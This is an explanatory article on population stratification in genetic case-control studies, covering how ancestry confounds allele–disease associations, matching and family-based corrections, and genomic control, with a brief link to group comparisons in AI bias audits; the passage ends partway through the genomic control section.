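# Population stratification in genetics and spurious group differences in AI bias audits

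## What is population stratification, and how does it create a false association?

Population stratification is a systematic difference in ancestry between the groups compared in a genetic study. It can make a stretch of DNA that has no effect on a disease appear to cause it or protect against it. Geneticists have worried about this problem since at least the 1980s and now routinely check for it. Anyone who compares two groups that differ in several ways at once can make the same mistake, including people who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for bias.

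Most human DNA is the same from one person to the next, but at millions of sites people carry different versions, called alleles. To find out whether an allele affects a disease, researchers often run a case-control study. They recruit people with the disease (cases) and people without it (controls), then count how many in each group carry the allele. They usually summarize the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a carrier is a case divided by the same odds for a non-carrier. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the allele makes people susceptible, and a ratio well below 1 suggests that it protects them (Hastie, Padmanabhan and Dominiczak, 2010, *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension*). A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, repeats this comparison at hundreds of thousands of sites.

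An allele can be associated with a disease without contributing to it. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a harmless allele may be inherited with a harmful one nearby and serve as a marker for it. In a population that mates at random, this link weakens quickly with distance along the chromosome. Association studies rely on this to work out roughly where the real cause lies. Pritchard and Donnelly (2001), in *Case-control studies of association in structured or admixed populations*, describe how the inference fails when the population contains subgroups with different ancestries. A marker may then be strongly associated with the disease even though the real cause lies on another chromosome or is not genetic.

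In genomic research, "ancestry" is supposed to mean genetic relatedness, but Chaturvedi, Voight and colleagues (2025) point out in *Race, ethnicity and ancestry in global diabetes research* that researchers frequently infer it from where a person's forebears lived. Place of origin is also associated with diet, income and surroundings. A difference in disease between two ancestries can therefore distort the results of a genetic study even if it has no genetic explanation.

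### The two conditions, and an example

Stratification can produce a false association between an allele and a disease only if both differ in frequency between ancestries. The ancestry with more disease supplies more than its share of the cases, so alleles that are more common in that ancestry are overrepresented among the cases. Ancestry is then a confounder, a factor related to both of the things being compared that creates an association between them or hides a real one.

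Suppose a region contains two populations of 10,000 people each. In population 1, 60% of people carry a certain allele and 2% have a certain disease. In population 2, 20% carry the allele and 8% have the disease. The allele has no effect on the disease, so within each population, ill and healthy people carry it equally often.

| | Cases | Carriers among cases | Controls | Carriers among controls | Odds ratio |
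|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 9,800 | 5,880 (60%) | 1 |
| Population 2 | 800 | 160 (20%) | 9,200 | 1,840 (20%) | 1 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 19,000 | 7,720 (41%) | 0.57 |

A researcher who pools the two populations finds the allele in 28% of cases and 41% of controls. The odds ratio is about 0.57, so the allele appears to protect against the disease. The figures in the bottom row are correct, but the association arises because four-fifths of the cases come from population 2, where the allele is rare, while the controls come from the two populations in nearly equal numbers.

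The false association disappears if either condition is removed. If 5% of people were ill in both populations, each would supply half the cases and half the controls, and carriers would make up 40% of both groups. If 40% of people carried the allele in both populations, carriers would make up 40% of cases and controls wherever the cases came from. If the disease rates were swapped, so that population 1 had the 8% rate, the same inert allele would show an odds ratio of about 1.67 and appear to raise the risk of disease. Hastie and colleagues put most published genetic effects on common complex diseases at odds ratios of roughly 1.1 to 1.5, so a false association of this size would look stronger than most true ones.

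The false association comes directly from a difference in ancestry between cases and controls. That difference usually arises because disease rates differ between populations, but careless recruitment can also produce it. One heart disease comparison, which geneticists later examined for stratification, took its cases from Cleveland and its controls from random telephone dialling in Atlanta. The difference in ancestry can also be one that nobody would think to record. Pritchard and Donnelly mention a sample of healthy white people born in the northwest of England, in which the frequencies of alleles at one immune-system gene seemed to vary with the parents' social class. A possible explanation is that Irish, Scottish and Welsh immigration had left the classes with slightly different ancestries. If so, a study there could find a false association simply because its controls were richer than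 its cases.

### The Gm haplotype and diabetes

The standard real example comes from the Pima and Papago, two Native American peoples of Arizona with an extremely high rate of type 2 diabetes. In *Gm3;5,13,14 and type 2 diabetes mellitus*, William Knowler and colleagues (1988) studied 4,920 of them, looking at a haplotype (a set of neighbouring alleles that people inherit as a block) in the genes for the antibody immunoglobulin G. About 8% of people with this Gm haplotype had diabetes, compared with about 29% of those without it. Taken at face value, this difference means that the haplotype strongly protects against diabetes.

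Many people in the sample, however, had some recent European ancestry. The haplotype is much more common in Europeans, whether or not they have diabetes, and the participants without diabetes had more European ancestry on average than those with it. Both conditions therefore held. When Knowler and colleagues grouped people by their reported degree of Native American heritage and compared carriers with non-carriers within each group, the protective effect disappeared. *Population Stratification in the Context of Diverse Epidemiologic Surveys Sans Genome-Wide Data* (Oetjens, Brown-Gentry and colleagues, 2016) still uses this study as its classic example of an association that arose because cases and controls did not match on ancestry.

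The people in this case had varying proportions of ancestry from two sources, which geneticists call admixture, rather than belonging to two separate populations as in the invented case above. Dividing them by level of heritage turned this continuous variation into strata, subsets whose members are alike on the confounder. The haplotype did predict who had diabetes in this community, and an insurer who cared only about prediction could have used it. But it would have been wrong to conclude that the haplotype, or a gene next to it, was protecting anyone.

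In the field's best-known example, the researchers caught the problem themselves. Pritchard and Donnelly remarked in 2001 that there were surprisingly few clear cases of a study misled by population structure, given how much people worried about it. They thought this was partly because, until shortly before, researchers had no direct way to check for it. Many reported associations did fail to replicate, but the habit of publishing only positive results could also explain those failures.

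### Why a larger sample makes it worse

Collecting more data does not remove a false association caused by population stratification. In the invented example, a study with 100 cases and 100 controls would on average find an odds ratio of 0.57 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 1.03. Because that interval includes 1, the researchers would probably not report an association. With 1,000 of each, the odds ratio is still 0.57, but the interval shrinks to roughly 0.47 to 0.69. The result now passes even the strict threshold used in GWAS, which requires a probability below 5 in 100 million that so large a difference would arise by chance. The difference did not arise by chance, but because the cases and controls were drawn from different mixtures of people. A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling people, but not for this difference between the groups they were drawn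 from.

Pritchard and Donnelly give a formula for the damage, adapted from the statisticians Bernie Devlin and Kathryn Roeder. The usual test of an allele produces a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the observed counts depart from what one would expect if allele and disease were unrelated. For harmless alleles this statistic averages 1. Stratification inflates it by a factor λ, approximately

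$$\lambda \approx 1 + R F \sum_k (f_k - g_k)^2$$

where $R$ is the number of cases (and also of controls), $f_k$ and $g_k$ are the fractions of cases and of controls that come from subpopulation $k$, and $F$ measures how far the subpopulations differ in their allele frequencies. For closely related populations, such as those within Europe, $F$ is around 0.01 to 0.05; for the most divergent pairs of human populations it reaches 0.1 to 0.3. The two conditions are both visible in the formula. If allele frequencies do not differ, $F$ is zero, and if cases and controls have the same ancestry, the sum is zero. Either way λ falls back to 1.

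The sample size multiplies them. Pritchard and Donnelly take two equally large subpopulations with a subtle genetic difference ($F$ = 0.01) and a disease that is twice as common in one of them. The sum comes to 1/18, and with 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, λ is about 1.53 by the exact version of the formula. With 10,000 of each, the same calculation gives about 6.5. The ancestry imbalance is the same in both studies, but the larger one has the statistical power to detect it, so it appears as a false association between genes and the disease.

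Undetected relatedness is easy to confuse with population stratification because both inflate the test statistics across the whole genome. Standard tests treat every participant as an independent piece of evidence. But relatives share alleles, so if a study unknowingly includes cousins, or people from a few large extended families, a thousand participants may carry only as much information as, say, nine hundred unrelated ones. The researchers then understate their uncertainty, and too many alleles reach statistical significance. If relatedness is the only problem, estimates from many repetitions of the study would still centre on the true value, but they would vary more than the researchers believe. Stratification shifts that centre away from the true value. Calculating the uncertainty correctly therefore fixes the problem caused by relatedness but not the one caused by stratification. In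 practice the two often occur together, since shared ancestry is a very distant kind of kinship.

### How large is the bias in practice?

Researchers in the early 2000s agreed that stratification can mislead a study, since this follows from arithmetic, but they disagreed about whether it did so often enough, or badly enough, to matter. The answer affected research budgets. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying families, but families cost more to recruit than unrelated people, and the parents of patients with diseases of old age are often dead.

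In June 2002, *Cancer Epidemiology, Biomarkers & Prevention* published two papers debating how serious this bias is. Thomas and Witte (2002), in *Point*, discussed the concern about case-control studies of candidate genes, which researchers pick out in advance as likely to matter. Wacholder, Rothman and Caporaso (2002), in *Counterpoint*, replied that the bias was no major threat to conclusions about common gene variants and cancer. According to Jiang and Dong, in *False Positives and Population Stratification*, Wacholder and colleagues had calculated that ignoring ethnic origin among non-Hispanic white Americans would almost always bias a result by less than 10%, and sometimes by less than 1%. The bias should also shrink as a population becomes more mixed, because some ancestral groups push the result up and others push it down, so the errors partly cancel.

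Jiang and Dong tried to estimate by simulation how often stratification changes a study's result. They described a population made of two subpopulations using 17 quantities, such as the share of people in each, the allele frequencies and the risks of disease, and drew values for these at random from wide ranges a million times. Each time they checked whether a study of the divided population would give a different result, at the 5% significance level, from a study of a uniform population with the same overall allele frequencies and the same risk for each genotype. With 100 cases and 100 controls, the results differed in 4.8% of draws, and they concluded that the danger was generally small. But the rate rose with sample size, from 1.8% with 50 cases to 9.9% with 200 and 16.8% with 400. This increase surprised Jiang and Dong, though it is what one would expect from the formula for λ. Four hundred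 cases is a small study by present standards, so their conclusion applies mainly to studies smaller than those geneticists now run. The percentages also depend heavily on the ranges they chose, and they include missed associations as well as false ones.

*Assessing the impact of population stratification on genetic association studies* (Freedman, Reich and colleagues, 2004) tested for stratification in 11 real studies of conditions ranging from hypertension to schizophrenia. It compared cases with controls at 24 to 48 sites scattered across the genome and unlikely to be related to the disease. If the two groups had the same ancestry, they should have looked alike at these sites. None of the 11 studies showed significant stratification, but the test was weak because it used so few sites. Scaled to a study with 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, the data were compatible on average with a λ as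 high as 7.9.

Freedman and colleagues went back to one of the 11, a study of prostate cancer in African Americans that had shown no sign of stratification. They roughly quadrupled the number of sites and enlarged the sample to 474 cases and 476 controls. Stratification now appeared clearly, even though the study had recruited its participants from a cohort followed over time, a design that is supposed to keep cases and controls comparable. Their best estimate of λ, for 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, was 1.5. They calculated that in a scan of 100,000 sites, this would produce 31 results so extreme that chance alone should produce only one. A similar follow-up in European Americans found no significant stratification, although it could not exclude a λ of about 3. A year later, *Demonstrating stratification in a European American population* (Campbell, Ogburn and colleagues, 2005) did find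 stratification in a European American group, where the standard checks had missed it.

The two camps were to some extent talking about different studies. A bias of under 10% is a minor problem when testing a candidate gene with a large effect in a few hundred patients, but it is about as large as the effect researchers are looking for when they search the genome for alleles with an odds ratio of 1.1. As genetics moved toward genome-wide searches, ignoring stratification became hard to justify, and by 2010 Hastie and colleagues could report that researchers commonly tested and corrected for it even without a specific reason for concern. Chaturvedi and colleagues think that researchers still underrate hidden stratification in very large databases, even among the apparently homogeneous white participants in UK Biobank, a British health database.

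### From gene studies to bias audits

A bias audit tests whether an AI system treats or serves demographic groups differently. Auditors commonly use one of two methods. In a disaggregated evaluation, they report the system's performance separately for each group, such as the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong for Black speakers and for white speakers. With paired prompts, they give the system two inputs meant to be identical except for the feature that signals group membership, such as one job application under two different names. In both methods, auditors attribute a difference in results to the difference in group, so both are open to the geneticist's objection that the groups may differ in something else, such as the city where the speakers were recorded.

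Do bias audits of AI systems report false group differences when the groups they compare also differ in language, region, dialect or data source? If so, which of the geneticists' remedies for stratification would correct the audits?

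## How do geneticists match people on ancestry?

Matching cases and controls on ancestry removes the cause of stratification in a study of any size, but ancestry is hard to measure well enough to match on. Early studies relied on what people reported about their families. Later studies used participants' DNA. Comparing relatives gives the closest matches.

Researchers should choose the matches before they see the results. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), a statistical review, describes matching as part of a study's design. Researchers first form comparable groups from background information alone, as if planning a randomized experiment, and only then compare outcomes. In a case-control study they already know who is ill, so they should instead settle the matches before looking at the allele under test. Otherwise they could try several ways of matching and keep the one that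 gives the result they hoped for.

### Reported ancestry and birthplace

The cheapest approach is to ask participants how they describe their ancestry, or where their grandparents were born, and to compare cases only with controls who gave similar answers. Knowler and colleagues did this when they grouped people by reported Native American heritage. The method needs no laboratory work and removes large differences in ancestry, such as those between continents. But differences within a category remain, and a category such as "European American" is broad.

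Campbell and colleagues showed in 2005 how much ancestry can differ within such a category. They compared tall and short European Americans at a site in LCT, the gene for the enzyme that digests milk sugar, and found a strong association with height (P below one in a million). *Discerning the Ancestry of European Americans in Genetic Association Studies*, a 2008 follow-up, puts their sample at 2,189 people and notes that the association would have remained significant after correction for the hundreds of sites such a study typically tests.

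But both conditions for a false association held. The frequency of the LCT allele and average height both vary widely across Europe, and both follow ancestry from the northwest to the southeast. When Campbell and colleagues rematched the participants by the region of Europe their ancestors came from, the association became much weaker. They also found no association when they tested Polish and Scandinavian people separately. They concluded that stratification explained most or all of the original result. Matching by region is coarse, so some of the association could have remained even if the allele had no effect on height.

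Matching on reported origins did better here than the genetic checks of the time. Campbell and colleagues had measured 178 other sites in a subset of 368 participants, and the standard methods found no stratification. The 2008 follow-up detected the stratification and corrected for it using 300 sites in the same people. A genetic check can therefore miss a difference in ancestry if it uses too few sites, or sites that vary too little between the ancestries being compared.

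Reported origins are also imprecise because a person's ancestry may span more than one region, so two people who give the same answer can have inherited quite different mixtures. The laboratory trade magazine MLO reported in *Previous genetic association studies involving people with European ancestry may be inaccurate* that researchers at the US National Human Genome Research Institute had found clear evidence of mixed lineages among people whom large studies had treated as one homogeneous European group. The researchers too concluded that reported links between the lactase variant and height or cholesterol may not be valid.

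### Matching on measured genotypes

Nearly all the sites a GWAS measures are irrelevant to the disease, so researchers can use them to measure ancestry directly. They then need a way to quantify how genetically close two people are.

One way is to compute principal components, a few axes that summarize the main patterns of variation across all the sites. People with similar ancestry have similar positions on these axes, and the distance between two positions measures how much their ancestry differs. Another is to count how many alleles two people share. Lacour, Schüller and colleagues (2015), in *Novel genetic matching methods for handling population stratification in genome-wide association studies*, define the similarity of persons $i$ and $j$ as

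$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\left(1 - \frac{|g_{ik} - g_{jk}|}{2}\right)$$

Person $i$ carries $g_{ik}$ copies (0, 1 or 2) of the rarer allele at site $k$, and $N$ is the number of sites measured in both people. Suppose one person carries 0, 1, 2 and 1 copies at four sites and another carries 0, 2, 2 and 0. The pair scores 1 at the two sites where their counts match and 0.5 at the two where their counts differ by one, so their similarity is the average, 0.75. Four sites would give almost no information about ancestry, but Lacour and colleagues found that about 7,500 common variants were enough.

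*Clustering by genetic ancestry using genome-wide SNP data* (Solovieff, Hartley and colleagues, 2010) describes two earlier ways to match cases and controls on ancestry and presents a third. Luca and colleagues (2008) matched them using principal components, with statistical tests that assume the data follow particular distributions. Weihua Guan and colleagues (2009) used a weighted count of shared alleles instead. Solovieff and colleagues computed principal components, grouped people with similar positions on them into clusters, and matched cases to controls within each cluster. In a study of centenarians in New England, their clusters corresponded to groups such as Italians, Ashkenazi Jews and Scandinavians, judging by some participants' reports of their grandparents' birthplaces and languages.

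Once researchers have a measure of closeness, they must decide which control to pair with each case. Giving each case in turn the nearest free control works badly because early cases use up controls that later ones need. Lacour and colleagues instead used the Hungarian method, an algorithm that finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. That set can still include some poor matches. If one ancestry group has 200 cases and 100 controls, at least 100 of those cases must be paired with controls of other ancestries or left unmatched.

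Lacour and colleagues therefore checked every pair after matching. For each person, they counted how many members of the opposite group were genetically closer than the assigned partner. They kept the pair if both counts were below a limit, or if one of the two people had no closer candidate. The limit was the natural logarithm of the product of the number of cases and the number of controls. With 631 cases and 1,080 controls, it is about 13.4, so each person may have up to 13 closer candidates. They also tried a somewhat looser rule, which accepted any match within the same previously computed cluster.

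Lacour and colleagues tried to keep rejected and leftover people by adding them to existing pairs, which produced small groups with at least one case and one control each. They compared allele counts only within each group and added up the results. One of their tests repeatedly shuffled the labels "case" and "control" within the groups to check whether the total was larger than chance would produce. If the allele has no effect and the members of a group share their ancestry, the real labels should give about the same result as the shuffled ones.

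They tested this on simulated data for 1,845 people from 14 populations on four continents, with very uneven numbers of cases and controls from each. No allele had any effect, but an ordinary test still found an association at 16.7% of sites instead of the expected 5%, and λ was 1.99. Matching in groups brought the false positives back to 5% and λ to about 1. Strict pairing also controlled false positives, but kept only 1,254 of the 1,845 people when combined with the check on closeness.

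That loss matters when there is a real effect to find. Lacour and colleagues ran further simulations with one harmful allele and a strict significance threshold of 1 in 10,000. One version of their test detected the allele in 60% of data sets with matched groups but only 45% with matched pairs. The usual alternative to matching is to keep everyone and include the principal components in a regression. This detected the allele in 68% of data sets when the researchers used the right number of components.

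Solovieff and colleagues obtained a more favourable result for matching. With 2,000 cases and 2,000 controls in each analysis, matching found true associations 1 to 23.4 percentage points more often than adjusting an unmatched sample for ten components. But matching usually leaves some controls unused, and an adjusted analysis can include them. When the researchers added another 1,000 to 1,500 controls, the adjusted analysis became more powerful than matching. Which method is more powerful therefore depends a good deal on how many people matching would exclude.

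### A possible false positive for Alzheimer's disease

Lacour and colleagues also found a case in which adjusting for principal components may have created an association. They reanalysed a German study of 631 people with Alzheimer's disease and 1,080 controls. One variant, in a region of chromosome 6 that contains many immune genes, gave very different results depending on the method:

| Analysis | P value for the variant |
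|---|---|
| No correction for ancestry | 0.003 |
| Adjusted for 13 components (multidimensional scaling) | 0.00000006 |
| Adjusted for 7 components (principal component analysis) | 0.0000005 |
| Matched groups | 0.013 |
| Mixed model (which allows for relatedness between all participants) | 0.03 |

Here, adjustment turned an unremarkable result into one that narrowly missed the usual GWAS threshold of 0.00000005, even though adjustment is supposed to weaken false associations. The cause was the first component, which had a correlation of 0.80 with the variant but almost none with the disease. Adjusting for components 2 to 7 alone gave a P value of 0.0006, and adding the first component lowered it to 0.0000005. When two quantities are so closely correlated, a regression can separate their effects only by relying on the minority of people in whom they diverge, so a chance pattern among those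 people can strongly affect the result.

A component that tracks one variant so closely may not measure ancestry. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Population Substructure and Control Selection in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, warn that a component can reflect variation in a single stretch of chromosome, and suggest checking which sites contribute most to it. Lacour and colleagues did find other support for their suspicion, since a much larger analysis of Alzheimer's disease reported no strong association near the variant.

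Still, this is one variant, and nobody knows for certain that it has no effect. Across the whole genome, matching removed less of the inflation than the other methods did. It lowered λ from 1.087 to 1.044, while the two component analyses lowered it to 1.027 and 1.021. The example is a good reason to run both kinds of analysis and investigate any large disagreement, but it does not show that matching is generally safer.

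### Matching on the risk of disease

Two people can differ in ancestry in ways unrelated to the disease, and matching on those differences means passing over good matches. Suppose ancestry varies along two axes, and only position on the first is related to disease risk. A case is at (0, 0), one control is at (0, 3) and another is at (2, 0). Matching by ordinary distance pairs the case with the control at (2, 0), which is 2 units away rather than 3, even though only the control at (0, 3) has the same risk as the case.

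Epstein, Duncan and colleagues (2012), in *Stratification Score Matching Improves Correction for Confounding by Population Stratification*, showed that this can leave confounding in a matched study. They proposed matching on the stratification score, which Epstein, Allen and Satten had introduced in 2007. The score is a person's probability of disease, predicted from genetic markers of ancestry. In the original procedure, as described in *Effect of population stratification on the identification of significant single-nucleotide polymorphisms*, researchers fit a model that predicts disease from the markers, calculate everyone's score, divide people into strata by score (typically five), and test each allele within the strata. The 2012 version replaces these broad strata with closer matches between cases and controls.

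The idea resembles the propensity score, which researchers use when they want to know the effect of a treatment but cannot assign it at random. A propensity score is the probability that a person receives the treatment, given their background characteristics. Among people with the same score, those characteristics are no longer related to who was treated, so a comparison between treated and untreated people is fair as far as those characteristics go. If carrying an allele $A$ takes the place of the treatment, and $x$ stands for ancestry, the two scores are

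$$\text{propensity score} = P(A \mid x), \qquad \text{stratification score} = P(\text{disease} \mid x).$$

Ancestry can create a false association between an allele and a disease only if it is related to both. Matching people on the propensity score removes its relation to the allele, and matching on the stratification score removes its relation to the disease, so either is enough to prevent the false association.

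In the invented example of two populations, 8% of people in population 2 were ill and 20% carried the harmless allele. Suppose there is also a third population of the same size, where 8% are ill but 50% carry the allele. The stratification score puts the second and third populations in one stratum, despite their different ancestry. Each supplies half of the stratum's cases and half of its controls, so 35% of cases and 35% of controls carry the allele, and no false association appears. The first population, where only 2% are ill, goes into a separate stratum.

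The stratification score is more practical than a propensity score in a GWAS because each person needs only one score for all sites, while a propensity score would need a new model for each of several hundred thousand alleles. But the stratification score has to be recalculated for each disease, and it is only as good as the model that predicts disease from ancestry. Strata can also be so broad that they group people with noticeably different risks.

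When Epstein and colleagues tested their version on African American participants in a GWAS of schizophrenia, it resolved confounding that existing matching methods did not. Simulations gave similar results. *Selecting External Controls for Internal Cases Using Stratification Score Matching Methods* is more cautious about extending the method to exposures other than genes, because such exposures may be continuous rather than simply present or absent, and researchers may measure them only after a person has become ill, which violates assumptions behind the propensity score. The timing problem does not arise with inherited alleles, since people have them from conception.

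### Controls borrowed from other studies

Controls recruited for a different study, in a different place, may well differ in ancestry from the cases. Researchers are tempted to use them because genotyping was expensive and many studies have shared their data, which lets a new study spend its whole budget on cases.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of this by swapping the control groups of two American cancer studies, both restricted to people who described themselves as being of European descent. One study compared about 1,170 men with prostate cancer to 1,094 controls from the same screening trial, and the other compared 1,140 nurses with breast cancer to 1,138 other nurses. With their original controls, the prostate cancer study had a λ of 1.025 and the breast cancer study had a λ of 1.005. Comparing the prostate cancer cases with the control nurses raised λ to 1.090, and comparing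 the breast cancer cases with the screening trial's controls raised it to 1.062.

Even small increases in λ like these add false positives, and proportionally more at the strict significance levels geneticists rely on. In the comparison with a λ of about 1.06, Yu and colleagues found 14% more false positives than expected at the 5% significance level and 30% more at the 0.1% level. Adjusting for a few well-chosen components lowered λ in the two comparisons to 1.032 and 1.006, almost as low as in the original studies. So borrowed controls can work if researchers measure ancestry well. However, the two studies used equivalent genotyping chips, which made this an easier test than many real cases.

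Solovieff and colleagues compared the New England centenarians with controls from the genotyping company Illumina's database of about 3,600 people. λ was 1.44 with controls chosen at random and 1.07 with 745 controls chosen to match the centenarians' ancestry clusters. Adjusting the unmatched sample for four components gave a λ of 1.04, but 19 associations that were highly significant in the matched analysis no longer passed the same threshold. They took this as a sign that the adjustment had reduced statistical power.

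The 19 associations may not all have been real, though. In 2011 *Science* retracted the first report of this longevity study because technical errors in one of the genotyping chips had produced false associations. The researchers removed the unreliable sites and published a new analysis, *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans*. They also checked whether their matching had left any stratification behind by adjusting the matched data for components. The results for their 281 selected variants hardly changed, which suggests that little stratification remained, but this kind of check could not have detected the faulty chip readings.

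Laboratory differences are dangerous because they often coincide with the difference between cases and controls. *Using previously genotyped controls in genome-wide association studies* (Mitchell, Fornage and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Stroke Genetics Network dealt with them. The network had money to genotype about 11,000 people. It spent nearly all of it on people who had had a stroke and used some 27,000 previously genotyped controls. It could then expect to detect odds ratios as low as 1.11 to 1.18, depending on how common the allele was. With half as many cases and the same total number of controls, the range would have been 1.14 to 1.23.

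But one laboratory in Baltimore had processed the new cases, while other projects had genotyped most of the controls earlier, on different chips. If one chip misreads a site slightly more often than another, an allele there will appear more common in one group. Like ancestry, this error meets both conditions for a false association, and even perfect matching on ancestry does not remove it.

Researchers could not match on the laboratory either. Matching requires overlap, meaning every stratum must contain members of both groups. If all the cases come from one laboratory and all the controls from another, no such stratum exists. Mitchell and colleagues got around this by having the Baltimore laboratory re-genotype sets of 30 people from five of the control populations alongside the cases. Any disagreement between two readings of the same person's DNA had to be a measurement error, so they excluded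 all 17,401 sites with at least one disagreement. They could not find suitable existing controls for the Belgian and Polish cases, so they genotyped local controls together with those cases.

### Comparing members of the same family

Geneticists can match ancestry more closely within families than with any database. At each site, a parent has two alleles and passes one to a child at random. The allele the parent did not pass on is an ideal control because it comes from the same person, and so from exactly the same ancestry.

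Spielman, McGinnis and Ewens (1993), in *Transmission test for linkage disequilibrium*, turned this into the transmission disequilibrium test. They wanted to settle a question about type 1 diabetes. Population studies had consistently found an association between the disease and certain alleles beside the insulin gene, but it was unclear whether the association reflected a nearby cause. The test requires DNA from people with the disease and from their parents. For every parent, researchers record which allele the ill child received and which it did not. Here are invented figures for 200 ill children, and so for 400 parents, at a site with two alleles called M1 and M2:

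| | M1 not transmitted | M2 not transmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M1 transmitted** | 100 | 75 | 175 |
| **M2 transmitted** | 45 | 180 | 225 |
| **Total** | 145 | 255 | 400 |

The 100 parents in the top left cell have two copies of M1, and the 180 in the bottom right have two copies of M2. They could pass on only one kind of allele, so they provide no evidence. The other 120 parents have one copy of each. If M1 has nothing to do with the disease, about 60 of them should have passed it on, but 75 did. With $b$ for the 75 and $c$ for the 45, the test statistic is

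$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(75-45)^2}{120} = 7.5$$

which corresponds to a P value of about 0.006. Ill children received M1 more often than chance would explain.

Ancestry cannot produce this result. If the disease is more common in an ancestry where M1 is also common, the sample will contain more parents with two copies of M1, but the test excludes them. A parent with one copy of each allele is equally likely to pass on either, whatever their ancestry. This depends on inheritance being random, which *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis* tested by sequencing a large number of human sperm. The two alleles appeared in the proportions predicted by Mendel's first law. The test can still detect a harmless allele that lies close to a harmful one, but gene studies are designed to find that kind of association.

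In the invented example, the researchers had to genotype 600 people to obtain only 120 useful observations, and they needed both parents of every patient. Geneticists have developed versions of the test for incomplete families. *Transmission/Disequilibrium Tests Incorporating Unaffected Offspring* mentions one that needs only one parent and another that compares patients with their healthy siblings.

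Sibling comparisons work for the same reason as the original test. Full siblings have the same parents, so any genetic difference between them comes from the random choice of alleles each parent passed on. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, applied the idea to 178,076 siblings from 77,832 families. If one sibling has two copies of an allele and the other has one, the family average is 1.5, and the siblings differ from it by +0.5 and −0.5. Howe and colleagues estimated whether those deviations went along with differences in 25 traits, such as height. They then analysed the same people in the ordinary way, without the family average, and compared the sizes of the estimated effects. The effects became clearly smaller within families for seven traits:

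| Trait | Reduction within families | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 67% | 4% to 130% |
| Age at first birth | 52% | 30% to 75% |
| Depressive symptoms | 50% | 18% to 82% |
| Educational attainment | 47% | 41% to 52% |
| Cognitive ability | 22% | 6% to 37% |
| Ever having smoked | 19% | 9% to 30% |
| Height | 10% | 8% to 12% |

For most of the other traits, including body mass index and blood pressure, the two analyses gave similar answers. Howe and colleagues had adjusted for principal components in both analyses, so the associations that shrank had already survived the standard correction. For education, the alleles' apparent effect shrank by nearly half.

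Stratification accounts for only part of that half, because sibling comparisons also remove the effects of parents' alleles on the home their children grow up in. An allele that leads parents to stay longer at school may help their children's education even if the children don't inherit it. People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which creates associations between otherwise unrelated alleles. Howe and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so 47% is an upper limit on stratification's contribution, if the estimate is right. Sibling comparisons also don't remove all bias, because siblings can influence each other.

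The main drawback of family studies is that large databases contain few complete families. Of 408,254 people whom UK Biobank classes as white British, only 35,259 have a sibling with genotype data, by the count of Guan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Family-based genome-wide association study designs for increased power and robustness*. Much recent work therefore tries to get more information from incomplete families. The basic model is a regression that includes the parents:

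$$y = \delta g + \alpha g_{\text{par}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the trait, $g$ is the number of copies of the allele that a person carries, $g_{\text{par}}$ is the number that the two parents carry together, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. A person inherits half of the parents' copies on average, and departures from that half are random, so $\delta$ measures the effect of the person's own allele without bias from stratification.

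If the parents' genotypes are missing, researchers can estimate them from relatives' genotypes. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* did this in 2022 for 39,614 people in UK Biobank who had at least one sibling or parent in the data. The resulting effect estimates correlated with those from ordinary GWAS at 0.74 for educational attainment but only 0.49 for cognitive ability.

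Guan and colleagues also included people without any relatives in the database, filling in their missing parental alleles from the average frequencies in the sample. This increased the effective sample size by 47% to 107%, depending on the trait, compared with using sibling differences alone. But average frequencies are wrong for people whose ancestry is not average, so the method brings back some of the bias that family designs are meant to avoid. In simulations, the bias became detectable when two subpopulations differed about as much as Europeans and East Asians do ($F$ = 0.1). For samples with mixed ancestry, Guan and colleagues recommend another estimator that relies only on random inheritance. It increased the effective sample size by only 10% to 21%, but it could include people of any ancestry.

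Researchers are now applying the same logic to polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many alleles to predict a trait. *Estimation of direct and indirect polygenic effects and gene–environment interactions* (2026) does this for families with one ill child and two genotyped parents. The parents' part of such a model is harder to interpret than the child's. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, a 2026 study of a large Norwegian family cohort, explains that this part can reflect how parents shape their children's surroundings, but also stratification and the choice of similar partners. The regression moves the confounding out of $\delta$ and into $\alpha$, so researchers who want to measure parents' influence still have to deal with it.

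## How do geneticists detect and adjust for ancestry without matching, and when does that fail?

Matching leaves people out, and few databases contain many complete families, so most researchers keep everyone they have genotyped and account for ancestry in the analysis. To do this, they use the thousands of sites in the genome that presumably have nothing to do with the disease. Freedman and colleagues used a few dozen such sites to check whether cases and controls differed in ancestry. With thousands, researchers can measure the difference and correct for it. *Accommodating population stratification in case-control association analysis* (Zhang, Xiao and Wang, 2009) identifies the use of such sites as the common basis of genomic control, structured association and principal components, the usual methods at the time.

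Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for stratification using only the site being tested. When a population consists of separate groups, more people than expected carry two copies of the same allele, and their test allows this excess to differ between cases and controls. In a study of 868 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 1,194 controls, the test weakened many associations but kept the one in a region of immune genes on chromosome 6. But stratification also changes the allele's frequency, and geneticists cannot tell from one site whether such a change comes from ancestry or a real effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their test could not remove the confounding completely.

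### Genomic control

Devlin and Roeder (1999), in *Genomic Control for Association Studies*, proposed the simplest method. Researchers test every site as usual, check whether the test statistics are too large overall, and shrink them all by the same factor. They estimate that factor, λ, as

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{median}(\chi^2_1, \chi^2_2, \ldots, \chi^2_M)}{0.456}$$

where $\chi^2_j$ is the test statistic at site $j$ and $M$ is the number of sites. The 0.456 is the median that one would expect without any inflation. (The statistic is the square of a standard normal variable, which lies within 0.675 of zero half the time, and 0.675 squared is 0.456.) The median is a better guide than the average here because a few real associations with enormous statistics hardly move it.

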